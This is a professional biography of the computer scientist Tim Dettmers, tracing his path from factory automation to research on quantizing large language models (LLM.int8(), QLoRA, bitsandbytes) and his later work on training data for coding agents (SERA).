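# Tim Dettmers: a professional biography

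## Education and early career, from factory software to a doctorate

Tim Dettmers is a German computer scientist who works on making large neural networks run on cheap hardware. He is known for his work on quantization, which means storing a network's numbers in fewer bits, and for bitsandbytes, the open-source library in which he released his methods. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and does research at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, according to Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that made him an early-career fellow in 2024. He left school without a diploma, wrote software for milk factories and took a mathematics degree by distance learning. He then earned a master's in Switzerland and, in 2024, a doctorate from the University of Washington.

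### Parameters, GPUs and quantization

A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's output fits the data. A large language model has billions of parameters, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. This is usually done on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once. A GPU works fast only on data that fits in its own memory, and most people's GPUs have too little for a large model. A model with 175 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 350 gigabytes, while a good consumer card holds a few dozen. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a task by training it further on a smaller set of data, normally needs even more memory because the software must keep extra statistics for every parameter it changes.

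Quantization saves memory by using fewer bits for each number. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method, which is to divide a group of numbers by a constant so that they fit a fixed range, find the nearest value that the smaller format can hold, and store only that value's position in the list of possible values. Eight bits allow 256 values, against 65,536 for 16 bits. For example, to store 0.5, −1.2 and 3.0, the simplest 8-bit scheme multiplies each by 127/3, so that the largest becomes 127, and rounds the results to 21, −51 and 127. Converted back, these are about 0.50, −1.20 and 3.00, so hardly any precision is lost. If the group also contains a 60, the multiplier falls to 127/60, and the same three numbers come back as about 0.47, −1.42 and 2.83. Outliers like the 60 are a large part of what makes quantization hard.

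Rounding errors affect neural networks less than most scientific software. In a fluid simulation, an early error distorts everything that follows, so people prefer to compute in 64 bits. Dettmers made this comparison in 2023 on Manifold, a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, and said that neural networks work fine with 32 or 16 bits, and with 8 after a few tricks.

### School, apprenticeship and the milk factories

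The same interview is Dettmers's fullest account of his early life, and nearly everything in this report about his life before 2013 comes from it. He grew up in a small village. He is dyslexic, but his teachers did not recognise it, and he did so badly that the school made him leave without a diploma. He struggled even in mathematics once the problems were written as paragraphs of text. One teacher, in computer science, thought he had a talent he could use.

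After a few internships that led nowhere, he began a German apprenticeship, splitting his week between a company and a vocational school. He chose a new course for mathematical software developers over ordinary programming, expecting it to be difficult, but found it easy. He credits the teaching, which had him solve practical problems by programming. Teachers at the vocational school stopped calling on him because they assumed he knew the answer, whereas all his earlier teachers had assumed he didn't. He told Manifold that this contrast taught him not to trust other people's judgement of him.

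He then spent three years in factory automation, mostly in food plants and, as he says in Interconnects' *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI* (November 2024), "a lot of milk factories". He specialised in connecting the plants' data systems. The software gathered readings from the machines, passed them to the person who controlled the whole line, and gave management summary reports on performance. Engineers call this kind of software SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). It at least loosely resembles his later work, much of which concerns how data moves through a machine and where it is delayed. An author note on the developer site of the chipmaker NVIDIA, from his time as a master's student, also mentions three years in automation. Such notes usually come from the person they describe, so it shows little more than that he has told the story consistently.

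German universities would not admit him without a diploma, but the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, accepted him. He started with psychology after reading some philosophy and neuroscience. He could write essays on a computer without trouble, but the handwritten examinations were an obstacle, so he changed to applied mathematics, where he said "nobody cares what you write" so long as the symbols are correct. Dettmers says on his website that he took the degree while working as a software engineer in automation, though he dates neither. In the podcast he also said the Open University was more than 200 years old, when it dates from 1969. The error is harmless, but other figures he gives from memory may also be unreliable.

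The earliest firm date is 2013, when he was competing on Kaggle, a site that publicly ranks entrants by how well their models make predictions from a shared set of data. His website gives a peak world rank of 63, in the top 0.22 per cent. He had no university department around him and learned machine learning through the site. He wrote his own neural-network software, ran it on GPUs, and found that it did very well in some contests. In a blog post, Dettmers (2014) describes coming second in a contest to label tweets by the weather they mentioned. He credits the GPU's quick feedback more than its raw power. Beginners in deep learning work mostly by trial and error, and a fast machine lets them make more attempts each day. The contest result made him want to try several GPUs at once.

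His reading in neuroscience pushed him the same way. He told Hsu that humans are clever because they have a great many neurons, and that cooking gave them the energy to sustain these neurons, which most animals lack. He concluded that the neural networks of the day were too small and that more computation would improve them, though he admitted that he did not foresee how good they would get. Kaggle convinced him, and he began the long process of getting a doctorate.

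### Lugano, Microsoft and London

Dettmers took his master's in computer science at the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano. His single-author paper *8-bit Approximations for Parallelism in Deep Learning* (Dettmers, 2015) gives the university's Faculty of Informatics as his address. The paper is about a problem that his multi-GPU experiments had led him to. GPUs spend so long exchanging numbers that adding more GPUs may not help, so he sent 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. According only to his website, Fabio Crestani supervised him, he did two research internships at Microsoft under Chris Basoglu, on speech recognition and on memory-efficient deep learning, and he had a Google scholarship for 2016/2017.

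Dettmers's internship at University College London, in the Machine Reading Group under Sebastian Riedel, is better documented because it led to a paper. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017), which Riedel co-authored, lists Dettmers at Lugano, with a footnote saying he did the work on a research visit to UCL.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as a person, "born in" and a city. Real graphs lack many facts. In two well-known ones, more than 66 per cent of the people have no birthplace listed. A link predictor tries to fill in missing facts by scoring candidate triples. The popular predictors of the time represented each entity and each relation as a list of numbers, multiplied the three lists in a triple entry by entry, and added up the products. This is fast, but the only way to make such a model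 more expressive is to lengthen the lists, which takes an impractical amount of memory for a big graph.

The paper's model, ConvE, adds expressiveness another way. It arranges the subject's and relation's lists of numbers into two-dimensional grids, stacks them, and slides small filters across the result, as an image-recognition network does with a photograph. The filters pick up interactions between subject and relation, and the number of filter parameters does not grow with the graph. The model then turns the output back into a single list and compares it with every possible object at once. On a standard test, ConvE scored 0.26 with 0.23 million parameters, while the older DistMult model scored 0.23 with 1.89 million. (The score averages one divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 is perfect.) Scoring all the objects together also cut the time for one evaluation run from 3.34 hours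 to 35 seconds.

Independently of ConvE, the paper showed that many test questions in two standard data sets, WN18 and FB15k, were training facts turned backwards. Other researchers had noticed this in 2015, but the field went on using both sets. Dettmers and colleagues wrote a simple rule that just reversed known facts, and it matched or beat the best published models on both. FB15k already had a corrected version, so they built one for WN18, called WN18RR, and advised against using the originals.

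### Seattle, and two years at Meta

Dettmers then moved to the University of Washington to work under Luke Zettlemoyer, a researcher in natural language processing. He probably started in 2018, since his website lists a fellowship for 2018/2019 and *Sparse Networks from Scratch* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the university as the affiliation of both. The paper is about networks in which most weights are zero, which are usually made by training a full network and pruning it afterwards. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer instead keep the network sparse throughout training, removing weights as they go and adding new ones where a running average of the training signal suggests they would reduce the error most. They report the same accuracy as full networks, with training up to 5.61 times faster.

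During his doctorate, Dettmers also worked at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the laboratory of the company now named Meta. He told Interconnects that he was at Meta part-time for about two years. In *The best model for your team?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Dev Interrupted, he described the post as a sort of "long-term internship". One of his papers lists him as a "visiting researcher". All three descriptions may well refer to the same arrangement.

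The affiliations on his papers are a better guide to the dates of his time at FAIR. *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) lists him at both FAIR and the university in March 2021, as does the 8-bit optimizer paper that October. By August 2022, *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) lists only the university. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) does too, but a footnote adds that he did most of the research as a visitor at FAIR. Work on *BASE Layers* must have begun some months before it appeared, so two years from about mid-2020 to mid-2022 would fit, though none of the papers gives exact start or end dates.

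Dettmers has said in public at least twice that having fewer GPUs improved his research. At Meta he could run experiments on about 500 GPUs, but he picked problems that needed a lot of computing and, by his account, "didn't make good progress". Back at the university, with far fewer machines, he had to think about which problems were worth attempting, and he got further. In his 2026 account he adds that scarcity made him choose each experiment carefully and study the data closely, which led him to find things he would otherwise have missed.

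This is one person's recollection of one change of workplace, and the papers only partly support it. *BASE Layers* does seem to be the kind of problem he means, one that needs a lot of computing power. It describes a way to give equal work to each of a model's many sub-networks, or "experts", when each word fragment goes to just one of them. Lewis and colleagues trained most of their models on 128 GPUs for about two and a half days each. Their method only matched ordinary training on 8 GPUs and did better as they added more, so a student with one or two GPUs could hardly have seen the advantage.

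However, the 8-bit optimizers and most of *LLM.int8()* date from the Meta years, and with those two papers he brought quantization to large language models. That is substantial output for a period of poor progress. He does not name the discoveries he remembers making in Seattle, but they may include the analysis of outliers in *LLM.int8()*, since the footnote credits FAIR with most of the research but not all. He was also two years further into his training by then, which would have helped however many GPUs he had.

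In Interconnects, Dettmers estimates that the university had around 600 GPUs. Under a system he helped to design, professors bought machines for their own groups, and anyone could use the idle ones. He could usually get 100 or 200 GPUs that way, and when he later looked for a job he found that very few institutions had anything as good. In a university article by Lobos (2024), *Making language models accessible to all*, he calls the campus supercomputer, Hyak, "a game changer". Going from 500 GPUs to perhaps 150 was a real drop, but 150 is still far more than the single card under a student's desk that his research is meant to serve.

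Dettmers told Interconnects that he looks for a small version of a problem that runs in four GPU hours, then runs hundreds of experiments on it. A good result at that size often fails to carry over to a larger model, but a bad one lets him drop the idea. He prefers to spend two weeks building tools for this before he starts, and during his doctorate he wrote his own program to schedule jobs and work out which settings mattered. This way of working suits machines that are idle only some of the time.

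### The dissertation

The title page of Dettmers's doctoral dissertation, *Accessible Foundation Models: Systems, Algorithms, and Science* (2024), lists Zettlemoyer as chair of the reading committee, with Yejin Choi and Pang Wei Koh as the other members. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people adapt to many uses. Dettmers argues that as these models grow, the cost of hardware prevents almost everyone from studying or adapting them, so they can only send queries to a company's server. The dissertation aims to lower that cost at each stage of a model's life. For running and fine-tuning models, he relies mainly on quantization. For training from scratch, he presents SWARM, a method for spreading the job over computers on different continents with ordinary internet connections. He puts its effectiveness at 80 per cent of a supercomputer's.

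He also gives a personal reason for working on the subject. He told Manifold that he would not be where he is without the internet, because no ordinary institution was going to teach him. He thinks language models could do something similar for other people if they can access the models and learn to adapt them, and he wants people with the fewest resources to have that chance.

The university library released *Accessible Foundation Models* on 9 September 2024, free to read. By November, Dettmers was working at Ai2, and he was to become a professor at Carnegie Mellon afterwards.

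## The quantization research and the software that spread it

Dettmers published most of the work he is known for between 2015 and 2023, in a series of papers on storing numbers in 8 bits and later in 4. Outliers are a problem in all of them, and cause larger errors when fewer bits are available. In the earlier 8-bit example, an outlier of 60 only made the values around it less precise, but at 4 bits it can cause them to be rounded to zero.

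One example is the group 0.1, −0.4, 0.25 and 8.0, stored in a format that holds whole numbers from −7 to 7. The multiplier is 7 divided by the largest absolute value, or 0.875, which turns the group into 0.0875, −0.35, 0.219 and 7. These round to 0, 0, 0 and 7, so three of the four numbers are lost. Without the 8.0, the multiplier is 7/0.4, or 17.5, and the three small numbers become 1.75, −7 and 4.375. These round to 2, −7 and 4, which convert back to about 0.11, −0.40 and 0.23, crude but usable approximations of the originals.

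Dettmers has used three remedies. The first is to scale numbers in smaller groups, so that an outlier reduces the precision of fewer other numbers. The second is to store the outliers separately, and the third is to choose better spacing for the allowed values.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

In the 2015 paper from Lugano, Dettmers used 8-bit numbers to reduce the traffic between GPUs. His example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network with about 60 million parameters. One training step took a GPU under 100 milliseconds, but sharing the results among four GPUs took 128 milliseconds, so four GPUs used naively would be slower than one. In his 8-bit format, the number of leading zeros gives the power of ten, a single 1 marks where they end, and the remaining bits narrow down the value. Larger numbers have fewer leading zeros, which leaves more bits for precision. This suits training because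 larger numbers affect it most.

Transfers ran about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and AlexNet's error on a standard set of photographs barely changed (18.65 per cent, against 18.55 with 32 bits). In the paper, Dettmers also predicted a 50-fold speedup on 96 GPUs, against 23-fold with 32-bit numbers. He did not run such a system, but calculated both figures with a model built from his own measurements and published benchmarks. He checked the model against one known result, on four GPUs, and it came within about 1 per cent, which is weak support for a forecast about 96 GPUs. For four GPUs, the model predicted almost no benefit from 8 bits (a 3.67-fold speedup, against 3.53-fold with 32 bits).

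In 2021, Dettmers and colleagues introduced 8-bit optimizers, which save memory during training. Adam, a widely used algorithm for updating a model's parameters, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (how the error changes as the parameter changes) and one of the gradient's square. At 32 bits each, the averages take 8 GB for a model with a billion parameters, on top of the model itself. Storing them in 8 bits reduces this to 2 GB. The software expands the averages to 32 bits for each update, then compresses them again.

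They split the averages into blocks of 2,048 and scaled each block by its own largest value. They also adapted the 2015 number format and changed the network's input layer to steady the training. They then removed these changes one at a time to see which mattered. At 1.3 billion parameters, training without blocks broke down in four runs out of five, and in all five when the new input layer was also left out. With all three changes, a model of 1.5 billion parameters predicted text as well as its 32-bit counterpart and needed 8.5 GB less memory. They trained that model only once with each method because a run took most of a GPU-year, so there is little evidence of stability at that size.

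### LLM.int8() and the outliers

The problem also affects the many people who just want to run a model that someone else has trained. To do the multiplication itself in 8 bits, the software has to round both the parameters and the numbers that flow through the network. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues tested this on models of increasing size, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

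| Parameters | 32-bit | Plain 8-bit | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

Plain rounding modestly degraded the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, but it made the 13-billion-parameter model worse than the 2.7-billion one. For each word fragment, every layer of a language model passes on a list of thousands of numbers. In the larger models, a few positions in that list hold values up to 20 times as large as the others, and these outliers caused the problem. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 of them while reading 2,048 fragments, but all in the same six positions.

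The model depends on these values. When the researchers zeroed the outlier positions, of which there were at most seven, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while zeroing seven random positions raised it by 0.1 per cent. Giving each fragment's list its own scale does not solve the problem either, since most of the lists contain outliers.

LLM.int8() takes advantage of the positions staying the same. The software picks out every position that holds a value of 6 or more and multiplies it by the matching parameters in 16 bits. It multiplies the other 99.9 per cent in 8 bits and adds the two results. The method shrank BLOOM, a freely downloadable model of 176 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.96, and the model fitted on a server with eight 24 GB consumer cards. The extra sorting takes time, and models below 6.7 billion parameters could run slower than in 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues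 also acknowledged that companies with many GPUs could use the method to serve more models on them, which might widen the gap the work was meant to close.

In a finding that applies beyond quantization, Dettmers and colleagues showed that the outliers spread smoothly when plotted against perplexity, although they seem to take over suddenly between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters when plotted against model size. They concluded that the change is not really sudden and that researchers might be able to predict it from smaller models.

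### Why 4 bits, and whether NVIDIA followed

The same amount of memory can hold a model with 30 billion 8-bit parameters or one with 60 billion 4-bit parameters. To find out which kind of model gives better answers, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran more than 35,000 experiments for *The case for 4-bit precision*. They took existing models of 19 million to 176 billion parameters, stored the parameters at 3 to 16 bits each, and scored the models on four tests of language understanding without further training.

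For a fixed number of total bits, accuracy rose steadily as precision dropped from 16 bits per parameter to 4, because the saved bits allowed a bigger model. At 3 bits accuracy fell, and the largest models in two of the families did little better than chance. Only the full-size BLOOM did very slightly better at 3 bits than at 4. Quantizing the parameters in small blocks helped a great deal. Giving each block of 64 parameters its own 16-bit scale adds 16/64, or 0.25, bits per parameter, yet in one family it improved accuracy almost as much as going from 4 bits to 5. Number formats with unevenly spaced values generally did better than whole numbers. Storing outliers separately, as LLM.int8() does, brought no benefit at 4 bits when only the parameters were rounded.

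The resulting advice was to use 4-bit floating-point numbers in small blocks by default. Storing numbers in fewer bits also makes models faster, because a GPU can take over 100 times longer to fetch a number from memory than to do arithmetic with it. But 4 bits is the best choice only for simple rounding methods. GPTQ, a more elaborate method that uses sample text to decide how to round, did better at 2 bits than simple rounding did at 3 when it also used blocks.

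Dettmers has said that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, announced in 2024, implement these findings. Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly, and in NVIDIA's own format, NVFP4, every 16 numbers share a scale. This is very close to what Dettmers and Zettlemoyer recommended. They had also asked whether chipmakers could design hardware around better number formats.

Still, "implement" is probably too strong. The experiments used 4-bit parameters but kept the inputs to each layer at 16 bits, whereas Blackwell reaches its full 4-bit speed only when both are 4-bit. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer wrote that busy services would need a separate study covering low-bit inputs. The format that did best in their tests, which spaces its values to match the data, is not the one NVIDIA built. The shared scale was not new either. The 8-bit optimizer paper cites a 2018 format, Hybrid Block Floating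 Point, as the closest earlier work. The paper may have influenced NVIDIA's engineers, but the matching design doesn't prove it, because they could have drawn on the older work instead.

### QLoRA

It was now practical to run a model at 4 bits, but not to fine-tune one. Updating all the parameters of LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, took more than 780 GB of GPU memory. That is 12 bytes per parameter, consistent with two for the parameter, two for its gradient and eight for Adam's averages. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced the memory needed to fine-tune the model to less than 48 GB, the capacity of a single professional card.

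Most of the memory saving comes from keeping the original model's parameters unchanged. QLoRA builds on LoRA, an existing method that adds small adapters to a model and trains only those. If a layer multiplies its input X by a table of parameters W, the adapted layer computes XW + sXL₁L₂, where s is a constant and L₁ and L₂ are two narrow tables. A W with 8,192 rows and columns holds 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ hold 262,144 between them if each is 16 numbers wide on its narrow side. Only the adapters then need gradients and Adam's averages.

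At 16 bits, the frozen model's 65 billion parameters take 130 GB, and at 4 bits they take 32.5 GB. QLoRA stores them at 4 bits, expands each table to 16 bits when a calculation uses it, and keeps the adapters at 16 bits throughout. During training, the error signal passes back through the frozen parameters to the adapters, and training can adjust the adapters to make up for some of the rounding.

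QLoRA's number format, 4-bit NormalFloat or NF4, relies on the fact that a trained network's parameters usually follow a bell curve centred on zero. Evenly spaced values would waste many of the 16 slots on the sparse edges of the curve. NF4 instead divides the curve into bins of equal probability, so that each slot should get about the same number of parameters. The values therefore sit close together near zero and further apart at the edges, and one of them is exactly zero. Across a range of models, average perplexity was 27.41 with NF4 (including the double quantization described next), 29.48 with the better of two ordinary 4-bit floating-point formats, and 34.34 with 4-bit whole numbers.

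Each block has only 64 parameters, so storing a 32-bit scale per block adds half a bit per parameter, or about 4 GB for the 65-billion-parameter model. Double quantization compresses the scales too, storing them in 8 bits in groups of 256, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per parameter and saves about 3 GB. The last component, paged optimizers, handles brief peaks in memory use when the training text is long by moving Adam's averages into the computer's ordinary memory and bringing them back when needed. Dettmers and colleagues found no slowdown from paging in one test but did not measure its effect on speed closely.

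Dettmers and his co-authors report that QLoRA matches 16-bit fine-tuning, and their results support this for the cases they tested. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models from 7 to 65 billion parameters averaged 53.1 per cent with QLoRA and 53.0 with 16-bit adapters. They had to put adapters on every layer to achieve this, because the usual practice of adapting only part of each layer fell short. But they compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only up to 3 billion parameters, and they say they did not establish a match at 33 or 65 billion.

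### Guanaco and ChatGPT

The work drew attention for Guanaco, a chatbot that Dettmers and colleagues made by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers. They reported that the largest version reached 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's performance after 24 hours of training on one GPU. The version of ChatGPT they used was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date. The score came from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, which gave marks out of ten to both chatbots' answers to 80 questions.

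Dettmers and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this number:

- The margin of error was 4.4 points either way, and many models' ranges overlapped.
- GPT-4 favoured whichever answer it read first. Guanaco scored 96.7 per cent in one order and 101.9 in the other.
- GPT-4 rated its own answers much higher than human judges did.
- Human judges agreed with one another only moderately, and the researchers themselves disagreed about many of the answers.

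On a larger set of 953 questions, GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT slightly ahead of Guanaco. On the 80 questions, human judges also ranked the smallest Guanaco above one nearly five times its size, which suggests the rankings were quite noisy. The paper's abstract says that chatbot benchmarks of the time were "not trustworthy" for measuring performance. Guanaco was a good chatbot for its cost, but the 99.3 per cent figure is far too precise. The memory savings don't depend on the comparison.

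### Later work on 4-bit fine-tuning

Other researchers soon improved on QLoRA. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that it saves memory during fine-tuning but not when the model is used, because merging the adapters into the model means converting everything back to 16 bits. A later method, QA-LoRA, avoids this by making the adapters fit the low-bit format. The criticism applies to QLoRA only if the user merges the adapters. Dettmers and colleagues list the 65-billion-parameter Guanaco at 41 GB with its parameters still at 4 bits, though the software then has to expand each table of parameters every time the model runs.

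In *CLoQ*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the adapters' starting values to bring each layer of the quantized model as close as possible to the original, so that the adapters correct some of the rounding error before training begins. They report better results than existing methods on language, arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, with the biggest gains at 2 bits. Dettmers and colleagues had left open how far below 4 bits fine-tuning could go, and these results suggest that it can work below 4 bits.

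### Sharing the work over the internet

Even at 8 bits, a model like BLOOM needs far more memory than one consumer graphics card has. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), a project on which Dettmers was a joint lead author, lets strangers run it together. Each volunteer's computer holds a few of the model's layers, and a user's text passes through a chain of these computers. With 8 GB cards, LLM.int8() cut the number of computers needed from 44 to 22, which halves the number of transfers between them. On 14 servers across Europe and North America, BLOOM produced 0.83 word fragments a second. A single data-centre GPU that kept fetching layers from ordinary memory managed at most 0.18.

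Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, did the same for training. A layer's calculations grow with the cube of its width, but the data it must send grows only with the square, so slow connections hamper large models less than one might expect. SWARM sends each piece of work to whichever computer is free and moves computers between stages when others drop out. The researchers trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud GPUs that the provider could withdraw at any moment, and it learned at a similar rate to a copy trained on 128 much faster GPUs.

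The dissertation's figure of 80 per cent for SWARM is a rough guide, since the paper's measurements vary widely. On the cheap GPUs, throughput was 92 per cent of what a perfect network would allow for a model that reused the same parameters in many layers, which cuts traffic, and 46 per cent for an ordinary model. Dettmers's earlier work on sparse networks also aimed to reduce the cost of training, but by a different method. He and Zettlemoyer report errors 6 to 15 per cent lower than those of other sparse methods on three image tests.

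### bitsandbytes

People generally use these methods through bitsandbytes, which packages the 8-bit optimizers, LLM.int8() and QLoRA's 4-bit formats, and few of them have read the papers. Switching to the 8-bit optimizers required changing two lines of code. Dettmers and colleagues released LLM.int8() and QLoRA already built into the model library of Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most openly available models. This ease of use probably contributed as much to the methods' spread as the research results did. Interconnects introduces Dettmers as the lead developer of most open-source quantization tools.

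By autumn 2026, bitsandbytes had reached 144.7 million downloads from PyPI, the standard source of Python software, including 3.6 million in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *bitsandbytes* page. The number of users is smaller, because automated systems reinstall the library every time they test a program and one researcher may install it on dozens of machines. But the library is still in use, since a version released on 27 August 2026 made up 59 per cent of the latest quarter's downloads.

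Dettmers no longer maintains bitsandbytes alone. PyPI's *bitsandbytes 0.45.3* page, for an older release, lists him as author and Titus von Köller as maintainer. Von Köller helped build LLM.int8() into Hugging Face's software in 2022. The code is now hosted under an organisation called the bitsandbytes foundation, and the project page lists Hugging Face and Intel as sponsors. Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation* lists support for chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple. The 4-bit formats also run on NVIDIA's GTX 10 series, gaming cards first sold in 2016.

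## Ai2, Carnegie Mellon and the move to coding agents

Dettmers had stopped working on quantization by the time the University of Washington released his dissertation. He changed fields in August 2024, after an academic job search that led to two posts. He became a research scientist at Ai2 that year, and he accepted an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, starting in autumn 2025. He was listed as an incoming professor among the speakers at the 2024 conference for PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library.

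He probably started on time, since in January 2026 he was writing about his first year in the job. Carnegie Mellon University lists him as a member of its FLAME Center, which studies foundation models, but doesn't give his department or start date. An unofficial web page, *Faculty Profile* (2026), lists him jointly in the machine learning and computer science departments. That may be right, but the page is unreliable, since it also wrongly gives Amsterdam as the place where he took his doctorate. A paper from January 2026 gives both Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon as his affiliations, and the host of Dev Interrupted introduced him with both titles soon afterwards. It is less certain whether he still held both posts at the end of the year.

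### Leaving quantization

Dettmers (2026) writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that he made the change partly because he thought research on quantization, and on efficiency in general, had reached diminishing returns. He also thought chatbots would not make people as productive as he hoped. Coding agents looked more promising to him. These are language models that use tools to read, edit and test code over many steps.

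His own results give the first reason some support. The 4-bit precision he and Zettlemoyer recommended already cuts a model's memory use by three-quarters compared with 16 bits, so even a perfect 2-bit method could save only another eighth of the 16-bit total. But CLoQ later made progress at 2 bits, which shows that there was still something left to find.

Dettmers's new colleagues at Ai2 had hoped he would help with efficient training, but he told them he was going to learn about coding agents instead, which he says felt selfish. The switch meant he published nothing for about a year, and he believes this put off students applying for doctorates. A break from work that began in February 2025, which he attributes to health problems, slowed him further.

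### Repairing an 8-billion-parameter model

Dettmers began with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must fix real bugs reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A fix counts if the tests that used to fail now pass and no others break. At the time, closed models solved about 30 per cent of the problems, while the 8-billion-parameter open-weight model he chose solved almost none.

He first downloaded and read trajectories from the best closed models. A trajectory is a record of the steps an agent took on a task. These models all worked much as a programmer does. They read the bug report, searched for the relevant functions, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, and edited the code until the script ran without an error. The small model failed mainly because it was bad at copying. An agent acts through tool calls, which are short commands in a fixed format. If it asks for "parse_date" when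 the function is named "parse_dates", it finds nothing. The small model would then drop a sensible idea and try something else.

Dettmers made the software match each name to the closest existing one, and the score rose from 0 to 7 per cent. The model also sometimes left out the tag that ends a tool call, and ensuring it was always present raised the score to 14 per cent. More fixes for inexact names brought it to 24 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o with the agent software of the time. He says he measured the noise in his results carefully, but he gives these figures only in the essay, without naming the model or the number of runs. If they are right, much of the small model's poor performance came from copying errors rather than weak coding ability.

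The fixes soon mattered less, because when he returned to full-time work, the newer Qwen 3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba mostly made correct tool calls without help. Such models needed more training data instead.

### How SERA makes its training data

During his break, Dettmers mentored Ethan Shen, an intern who had not worked on coding agents before. They first split the task in two, training a model to search code before training it to edit. In the search exercise, one model summarised a function and another had to find the function from the summary. Several models' scores on this exercise correlated almost perfectly with their scores on SWE-bench, which suggested that the exercise taught something relevant. By Dettmers's account, 500 examples made an 8-billion-parameter model almost as good at searching as the best models. They did not publish this because they hoped for a bigger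 result. Editing needed many more examples, and training on the whole task at once was much simpler and did nearly as well.

The usual way to produce examples of the whole task is to plant a bug in working code, have a strong "teacher" model repair it, and run the project's tests to check the repair. Preparing tests for many projects takes a lot of work, and Shen was working almost alone, with 32 GPUs, so the team gave up on running tests. They also noticed that when the teacher got only a vague description of a bug, it often tidied the code instead of fixing anything. Saurabh Shah, an engineer who joined them at this point, had seen in his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that incorrect examples often help. The team then stopped planting bugs as well.

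Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, describe the method they arrived at. The name stands for Soft-Verified Efficient Repository Agents, a repository being a project's collection of code. The process has five steps:

1. The software picks a random function in code that works.
2. It tells the teacher that there is a certain type of bug related to that function. (In his essay, Dettmers puts the supposed bug "downstream" of the function.) The teacher looks around and usually finds something to change, such as a missing check, inaccurate documentation or untidy code.
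3. The teacher writes up its change as a request of the kind programmers post on GitHub.
4. Starting again from the original code, the teacher receives only this request and tries to carry it out.
5. The software compares the two changes and keeps the second attempt if it repeats enough of the first.

The overlap is r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|, where P₁ and P₂ are the lines changed in the first and second attempts. If the first attempt changes ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, r is 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The verification is "soft" because two matching changes can both be wrong. The trajectories from both attempts can then train a smaller "student" model.

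Even the overlap mattered little. Shen and colleagues trained models on up to 7,400 examples, with thresholds ranging from no overlap to a complete match, and the models all scored about the same. They suggest that a student model mostly learns how to get from an instruction to an edit, which it can learn even from wrong edits. This may not hold for stronger models. On Dev Interrupted, Dettmers said that the process matters more than the exact outcome when the model is weak, and that reinforcement learning might eventually be necessary.

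When no tests are needed, a single project can supply a great many examples. The team compiled a list of 51 types of bug from studies of real software, so a project with 1,000 functions allows 51,000 different prompts (1,000 × 51). Dettmers counts these as 51,000 trajectories, though each prompt leads to two attempts and could produce twice as many. Both numbers are theoretical maximums. In their main data sets, which cover 121 projects, the researchers used each function at most three times with the same teacher and still collected more than 200,000 trajectories. It is unknown how much a fiftieth prompt about the same function would add.

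### SERA's scores and costs

The main model, SERA-32B, is a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on examples from GLM-4.6, a much larger open-weight model. Shen and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked. The table gives the percentage each model solved when it could take in about 32,000 or 64,000 word fragments at once.

| Model | Parameters | 32,000 | 64,000 |
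|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, before fine-tuning | 32 billion | 24.4 | – |
| DeepSWE | 32 billion | 42.2 | – |
| SERA-32B | 32 billion | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 24 billion | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 110 billion | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| GLM-4.6 (the teacher) | 357 billion | 60.8 | – |

SERA-32B beat DeepSWE, the best earlier fully open model in the comparison, by seven points. At the shorter length, it also matched Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, within the noise. At the longer length, it was five points behind Devstral-Small-2, partly because it was trained only on shorter texts, according to the researchers.

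In a separate comparison, a model trained on SERA's data scored 30.0 per cent, and one trained on data from SWE-smith, which plants bugs and runs tests, scored 25.3 per cent. Both started from the same model and used the same teacher and number of examples, 4,776 each. The researchers used only SERA examples in which the second attempt fully matched the first. SERA's cheaper method therefore seems to produce data at least as good as SWE-smith's.

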